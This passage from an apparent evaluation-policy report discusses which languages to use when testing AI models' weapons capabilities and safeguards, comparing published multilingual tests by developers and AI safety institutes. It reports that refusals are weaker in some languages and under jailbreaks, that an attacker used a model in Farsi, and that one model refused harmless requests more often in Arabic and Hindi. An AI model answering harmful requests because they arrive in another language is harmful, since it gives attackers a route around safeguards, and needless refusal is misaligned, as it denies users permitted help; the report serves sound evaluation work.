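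If Echo fails, the developer can repair the safeguards and run the 300 prompts again. It doesn't need to commission an expert-written test in Echo. To find out how serious the gap was, it can translate some of the model's answers into English and have its existing experts grade them. The grades will be unreliable because of translation errors, but they should show whether the answers are close to usable or plainly worthless.

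### Screening many languages first

The main difficulty with the expected-value score is that evaluators have to guess G before running any test. They can improve the guess by first running a cheap screen of many languages, then having experts test the ones with odd results.

A screen could combine the safety floor with two harmless measures of ability, such as a translated quiz on faulty laboratory procedures and a test of how well the model translates. With bilingual reviewers for the safeguard prompts, the first screen of 40 languages would cost $60,000 to $124,000, slightly less than the lowest estimate for one expert-written test. Checking the quiz's translations would add to that cost. For later models, the safeguard part would cost about $20,000 to $44,000.

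Translation is useful for screening because existing collections of sentences cover about 200 languages. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (Issaka, Rosas Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 14 open models translated from English with their scores on nine other benchmarks. For Phi-4, a fairly small model, the correlation between translation quality and reading comprehension across 115 languages was 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The researchers propose almost the same design as here, with translation as a first screen and specific tests where needed.

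The relationship was weaker for the abilities that matter most in a dangerous-capability test. The median correlation was 0.72 for mathematics problems and 0.62 for INCLUDE, the collection of regional academic and professional exams. A correlation of 0.62 means translation quality accounts for only about 38% of the variation between languages (0.62² ≈ 0.38). Issaka and colleagues also warn that a small number of their correlations are based on as few as three languages.

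Even the figure of 0.94 may overstate how useful translation scores are. Ability across the 115 languages ranges from excellent to almost none, and nearly any language test can separate those extremes. An evaluator choosing between Korean, Farsi and Russian needs to distinguish good ability from slightly better, and translation scores may not help much with that. The models were also small by the standards of late 2026.

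Other measures that need little or no new testing have similar strengths and limits. *Multilingual Definition Modeling* (2025) has models write dictionary definitions. It finds average correlations of 0.87 to 0.95 with three standard benchmarks, using about 0.5% of the text that one of them, MMLU, requires. *Litmus (Re)Agent* (2026) tries to predict a model's score in a language from published papers instead of running new tests. It checks the predictions by hiding some of the papers and comparing the predicted scores with the real ones. Its six tasks include code generation, mathematics and translation, but none concerns refusals or dangerous knowledge.

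LLM judges can grade much of the screen, and their instructions may not need translating, which would save work with 40 languages. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), whose test languages include Spanish and Basque, finds that judges give more consistent verdicts across languages when the marking guide stays in English. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, so the evaluator also needs people to check a sample.

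### What counts as odd

A low score in a low-resource language is not odd, and it is no reason to hire experts. The results worth following up are those that the evaluator would not have predicted from the English score and the model's general ability in the language. They include:

- a higher score on the harmless science quiz than in English
- a much higher rate of harmful answers than in similar languages
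- long answers containing technical or local details that the English answers lack
- frequent disagreement between the LLM judge and the human reviewer

If each language in a screen of 40 has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the evaluator should expect two false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 87% (1 − 0.95^40). Repeating the screen with new prompts in the languages that raised an alarm would rule out most of these before anyone paid for an expert. A translation error that affects both sets of prompts could raise the same false alarm twice, so a bilingual reviewer should also check the prompts.

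The result of the screen changes G, and the change can be large. Suppose that the screen raises an alarm in 70% of languages where a full test would reveal more risk and in 10% of languages where it wouldn't. Alpha started with a G of 0.10. If it raises an alarm, its new G is

(0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.44

Alpha's score rises from 0.010 to 0.044. Only Delta could then score higher, and only if the screen flagged it too. If the screen finds nothing odd in Bravo, Bravo's G falls from 0.45 to 0.21 and its score falls to 0.005. An evaluator who had chosen Bravo and Charlie before the screen would then have good reason to replace Bravo with Alpha.

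The 70% and 10% are guesses too, and a screen that relies on general ability might do worse. It would probably miss a fact about nerve agents that the model can recall only in Russian, because a harmless quiz wouldn't reveal it. Evaluators could measure the miss rate by occasionally running an expert test in a language that the screen had cleared, and trust the screen less if the test found a serious problem.

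For the same reason, a clean screen should not count as evidence that a model is safe in a language. *Multilinguality at the Edge* (2026) makes a similar distinction for ordinary benchmarks, some of which have more than 100,000 questions. Developers use shortened versions to guide their work between releases and full versions for published scores. A developer's safety report could state which languages had a full test and which had only a screen.

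### Ranking again for each model

A ranking made for one model may be wrong for the next. Training on more Korean text could raise G for Korean, and a new filter could close a gap in Swahili while opening one in Thai. Rerunning the screen for each major release would detect many of these changes at modest cost. T changes more slowly, so reviewing it once a year, as DLNSEO does with its language lists, is probably enough unless an attack or new intelligence justifies an earlier review.

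C changes most predictably, because much of the cost of an expert-written test is in writing it. Suppose the evaluator tested Bravo and Charlie on the first model, and repeating each test costs one unit, mainly for grading. With the same budget of 10, the evaluator can repeat both tests on the second model and add Alpha, Delta and Echo, for a total of nine units. So when a developer expects to release several models, the first ranking mostly determines which languages are tested first, and fewer languages go untested altogether.

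Because repeating a test costs less than running the first one, the ranking also favours the languages the evaluator chose at the start. If Charlie's first test finds nothing, its G for the next model might drop from 0.30 to 0.10, but its score would still double, from 0.0125 to 0.025, because the cost has fallen from 6 to 1. Repeating the test is good value, but several such tests could gradually use up the budget and leave nothing for a language that has just become dangerous. The evaluator would prevent this by reserving a fixed part of the budget, perhaps a fifth, for languages that have never had an expert test.

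## Which languages evaluators test now, and their reasons

Arabic, Farsi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian rank just below English on the evidence about threats. Each of the five appears in at least one published safety test, but no list in the table below includes all of them. Most of these tests measure safeguards rather than capability.

Three of the rows are joint tests by government AI safety institutes. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) describes a chat test and a cyber test. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test of AI agents.

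| Tester | Languages | What it measures | Harms | Reason given for the languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, standard requests | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Russian | Safeguards | General misuse, in 16 policy areas | None given with the results |
| Anthropic, harder requests | English | Safeguards | General misuse | None given with the results |
| OpenAI, simulated deployment | Those in a sample of ChatGPT conversations | Safeguards | Content that breaks OpenAI's rules | The sample should resemble real use |
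| Institutes, chat test | Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | Safeguards | Privacy, intellectual property, crime, jailbreaks | A spread of resource levels; native speakers available |
| Institutes, cyber test | English, Japanese, Korean | Capability | Cyberattacks | To see whether language changes the result |
| Institutes, agent test | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin, Telugu | Safeguards | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information | A spread of resource levels; native speakers available |
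| Apertus team, manual tests | English, French, German, Italian, Serbian | Both | Chemical, radiological and explosive weapons, disinformation and others | Languages used in Switzerland, one of them low-resource |

Amazon's CBRN uplift trial, described earlier, was in English. Google's 2025 model cards for Gemini 2.5 included an automated safety score covering several languages, but it measured compliance with general content rules, not dangerous capabilities.

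### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview gives a separate result for each of the seven languages. The model helped with 1.9% of harmful requests in Hindi, the lowest rate, and 2.5% in Mandarin, the highest, so language made little difference. The gaps between languages were larger relative to the rates for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model that Anthropic included for comparison.

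| Language | Harmful requests Opus 4.6 helped with | Harmless requests it refused |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.63% | 0.39% |
| French | 0.84% | 0.61% |
| Russian | 0.80% | 0.40% |
| Mandarin | 0.64% | 0.57% |
| Korean | 0.49% | 0.81% |
| Hindi | 0.41% | 1.11% |
| Arabic | 0.29% | 1.09% |

Opus 4.6 helped with harmful requests more than five times as often in English as in Arabic. It also refused harmless requests almost three times as often in Arabic. The two columns run in nearly opposite orders, which suggests that the model was simply more cautious in Arabic and Hindi, and no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. (The rates have no error bars, so some of the smaller gaps may be noise.)

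These are averages over many kinds of misuse, and an average can hide a serious weakness in one of them. Mythos Preview responded badly to more than a quarter of the requests about illegal drugs, yet its overall rate of harmless responses was 97.84%. Suppose all 16 policy areas count equally and a model helps with 8% of weapons requests in Korean but with no other harmful requests. Its overall failure rate in Korean would be 0.5%, lower than Opus 4.6's rate in English. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model still refuses weapons requests in Korean needs a separate result for those requests.

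Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview on a harder set of requests, but only in English, and the model responded harmlessly to 99.14% of them. There is no matching figure for Arabic or Russian, although in the institutes' chat test, safeguards outside English were weakest against jailbreaks.

In September 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 in the same seven languages but reported only one combined rate for the model without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions). The rate was 94.67%, about two points below Claude Fable 5. Anthropic attributes the lower score mainly to questions about drugs, but a combined rate can't show whether the model did worse in some languages than in others. The test left out the filters that Anthropic adds to its public products, so the results describe only trained refusals.

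Anthropic's Transparency Hub summarises the company's tests of newer models (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic gives Claude Opus 5.5 broader biological safeguards than Claude Opus 5, but judges that Opus 5.5 does not reach the threshold for developing novel weapons. As explained earlier, a test in a second language is most useful for a model in this position. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, Anthropic relied on automated tests of chemical and biological ability and did not run tests with human experts or participants. An evaluator could repeat such automated tests in another language without recruiting participants, though someone would still have to check the translations.

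OpenAI's approach tests the languages its users already use instead of choosing a set. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI sampled past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use of their data, had the new model write the last reply again, and counted how many of the new replies broke OpenAI's rules. Each language is therefore weighted by how much those users use it. This is a sensible way to estimate how much harmful content a model will produce in ordinary use, and it adjusts automatically when people start using a new language.

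Sampling conversations across all languages is a poor way to find a weakness in a language with few users. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment rules. If 0.5% of conversations were in Farsi and the model failed ten times as often in Farsi as in other languages, the 500 Farsi replies in a sample of 100,000 would add about 0.4 failures, raising the overall rate from 8.6 to about 9.0. OpenAI says its simulation is typically off by a factor of 1.2, much more than that rise. To notice the problem, OpenAI would have to draw a larger sample of Farsi conversations and report the results separately.

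### How the institutes chose their languages

Vij and colleagues explain that the ten languages in the chat test range from higher-resourced to lower-resourced, and that people at the institutes spoke them natively. Seah and colleagues give the same reasons for the languages in the agent test, which dropped Cantonese and Malay and added Hindi. Neither report mentions threat when explaining the choice.

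Seven of the ten languages in the chat test are official languages of participating countries, such as Kiswahili in Kenya and Malay in Singapore. The institutes also covered Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, which are not, so a language doesn't need a partner government if enough of its speakers work elsewhere. That is encouraging for Arabic and Russian, which are on neither list. Neither Russia nor any Arab country took part, but several participating countries have large Arabic-speaking and Russian-speaking communities.

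The institutes also tested languages that the developers didn't claim to support. One of the two chat models officially supported only English but could use other languages. One of the models in the agent test officially supported only three of the nine languages (English, French and Hindi). A developer that tested only its supported languages would miss others that attackers can already use.

For the chat test, the institutes took more than half of their prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. They did not use its category for CBRN and explosive weapons, which a future joint test could add without a new benchmark. This would extend the safeguard test but would not measure capability, because AILuminate measures how a model responds to harmful requests. MLCommons launched the benchmark in English in December 2024 and later added French.

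The agent test mostly used translated material, but Kenya's team also wrote ten new fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation. Local writers can include a scam or payment system that an English benchmark would leave out.

The cyber test comes closest to measuring whether dangerous capability changes with language. Japan and South Korea translated two sets of cyber tasks: Cybench, a collection of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, and a private French benchmark. The UK ran them on Mistral Large, a 2024 model, giving it ten attempts at each task. The institutes wanted to see whether the model's cyber skills changed when the instructions were in another language.

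The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published lessons about method from this test but no scores. Even an old model's scores in English, Japanese and Korean would be useful, because they would be direct evidence of whether an English cyber test covers other languages. The argument that it does rests mostly on results from ordinary programming tasks.

The United States helped to analyse the cyber results. Its testing centre, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In 2025 the centre asked models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, politically sensitive questions in English and Chinese to test whether they repeated Chinese government narratives. These questions did not test whether the models could help an attacker, but the same two-language design would suit dangerous-capability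 tests of Chinese models.

### Apertus 1.5

Xu and colleagues give a reason for every language they added to English in their manual tests. They chose German, French and Italian because these are common languages of Switzerland. They chose Serbian because it represents low-resource languages, uses a different alphabet and has a notable number of speakers in the country.

The team tested Apertus 1.5 with and without its trained refusals. It assumed an attacker with moderate skills who wants to make a weapon at home. It left out biological weapons because they need specialised equipment, and nuclear weapons because the parts are hard to get. The team accepts that frontier models need tests for both, but considers them a lower priority for a medium-sized open model.

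The copies without refusals wrote realistic-looking recipes in the cases the team examined. None had enough information to build a weapon at home from the recipe alone, and none went beyond what was already on the web. The team noticed that the model refused less often in Serbian, but still judged the model safe to release. In two of the other tests, the model usually warned users about harmful health advice and rejected false claims that a private person had faced a lawsuit, but it did both less reliably in Serbian. Without Serbian, the list would have contained only well-resourced European languages, and the team would have missed these failures.

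This does test weapons capability outside English, but the results are described rather than scored, so a reader can't tell how close the German recipes came to being usable or whether the Italian ones were worse. The team also gave early access to Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's centre for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats. Xu and colleagues don't say which languages the laboratory used.

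The Apertus team's automated tests show how much more multilingual testing developers do for general knowledge than for dangerous knowledge. The team ran one version of INCLUDE, the collection of regional exams, in 45 languages and Global MMLU in 15. It ran WMDP, the multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons, in only one, and the larger model scored 56.9%. Most of the WMDP questions are public, and running them in the other four languages of the manual test would have given a score for each language that could be compared with that one.

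### What rules and promises ask for

Developers can sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess CBRN and cyber risks, and their misuse tests must match the efforts a realistic attacker would make to get the most out of the model. If such an attacker would switch languages, developers arguably have to as well. A developer could reply that English already brings out the model's best work, which is often true of capability but is a weak reason to test safeguards only in English.

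A more specific rule might not help much with the languages of greatest concern. Kanepajs and colleagues want developers to report capability in the EU's official languages, which don't include Arabic, Farsi, Korean, Mandarin or Russian. Their rule would help treat EU citizens equally and find weak safeguards in languages such as Maltese, but the threat evidence gives little reason to spend experts' time on weapons tests in most official EU languages.

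At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, leading developers made voluntary commitments, including one to strengthen multilingual evaluation. That commitment mainly concerns how well AI serves people in different languages and settings. A developer could meet it by publishing a better test of medical advice in Hindi, without testing for weapons capabilities in any language other than English.

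### How the lists compare with the threats

The next table shows where the five languages of greatest security concern appear. It leaves out OpenAI's simulation, which has no fixed list.

| Language | Anthropic, standard requests | Institutes, chat and agent tests | Institutes, cyber test | Apertus, manual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Yes | No | No | No |
| Farsi | No | Yes | No | No |
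| Korean | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mandarin | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Russian | Yes | No | No | No |

Anthropic's list is the closest match, with four of the five. That doesn't show that Anthropic chose its languages by threat, because Arabic, Mandarin and Russian would also be on a list of widely spoken languages. It is more informative that the list includes Korean but not Spanish, which has about seven times as many speakers. Speaker numbers alone can't explain that, but customer numbers might, because South Koreans are heavy users of AI. Anthropic gives no reason with its results, and the list is consistent with more than one.

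Farsi is the clearest gap in that list, since the Iranian hacker mentioned earlier used Claude in Farsi. The list also includes no language with very little digital text, although some models' safeguards are weakest in such languages.

The institutes' lists suit the safeguard tests they ran, because those tests should include languages such as Telugu and Kiswahili whether or not a known armed group works in them. The lists would be a poor starting point for CBRN capability tests because they omit Arabic.

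The Apertus list fits a lone attacker living in Switzerland, roughly the person in the team's threat model. But anyone can download Apertus, and an attacker elsewhere might write to it in Arabic or Spanish.

Anthropic and the institutes between them cover all five languages for safeguards, but a score from one can't replace a missing score from the other because they used different models, prompts and graders. Anthropic counted a response as harmless if it didn't help with the harm, while the institutes also required it to be relevant. Anthropic's rate of 99.7% in Arabic and the institutes' rate of 85% across ten languages therefore don't show that Arabic is safer.

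Developers could close the Farsi gap quickly. The institutes have already translated their Farsi prompts, had native speakers check them, and published them with the rest of the chat test. To use them on a new model, a developer would only need to collect the model's answers and grade them. The prompts contain no weapons questions, so the developer would still need to add some and find a Farsi speaker to check them.
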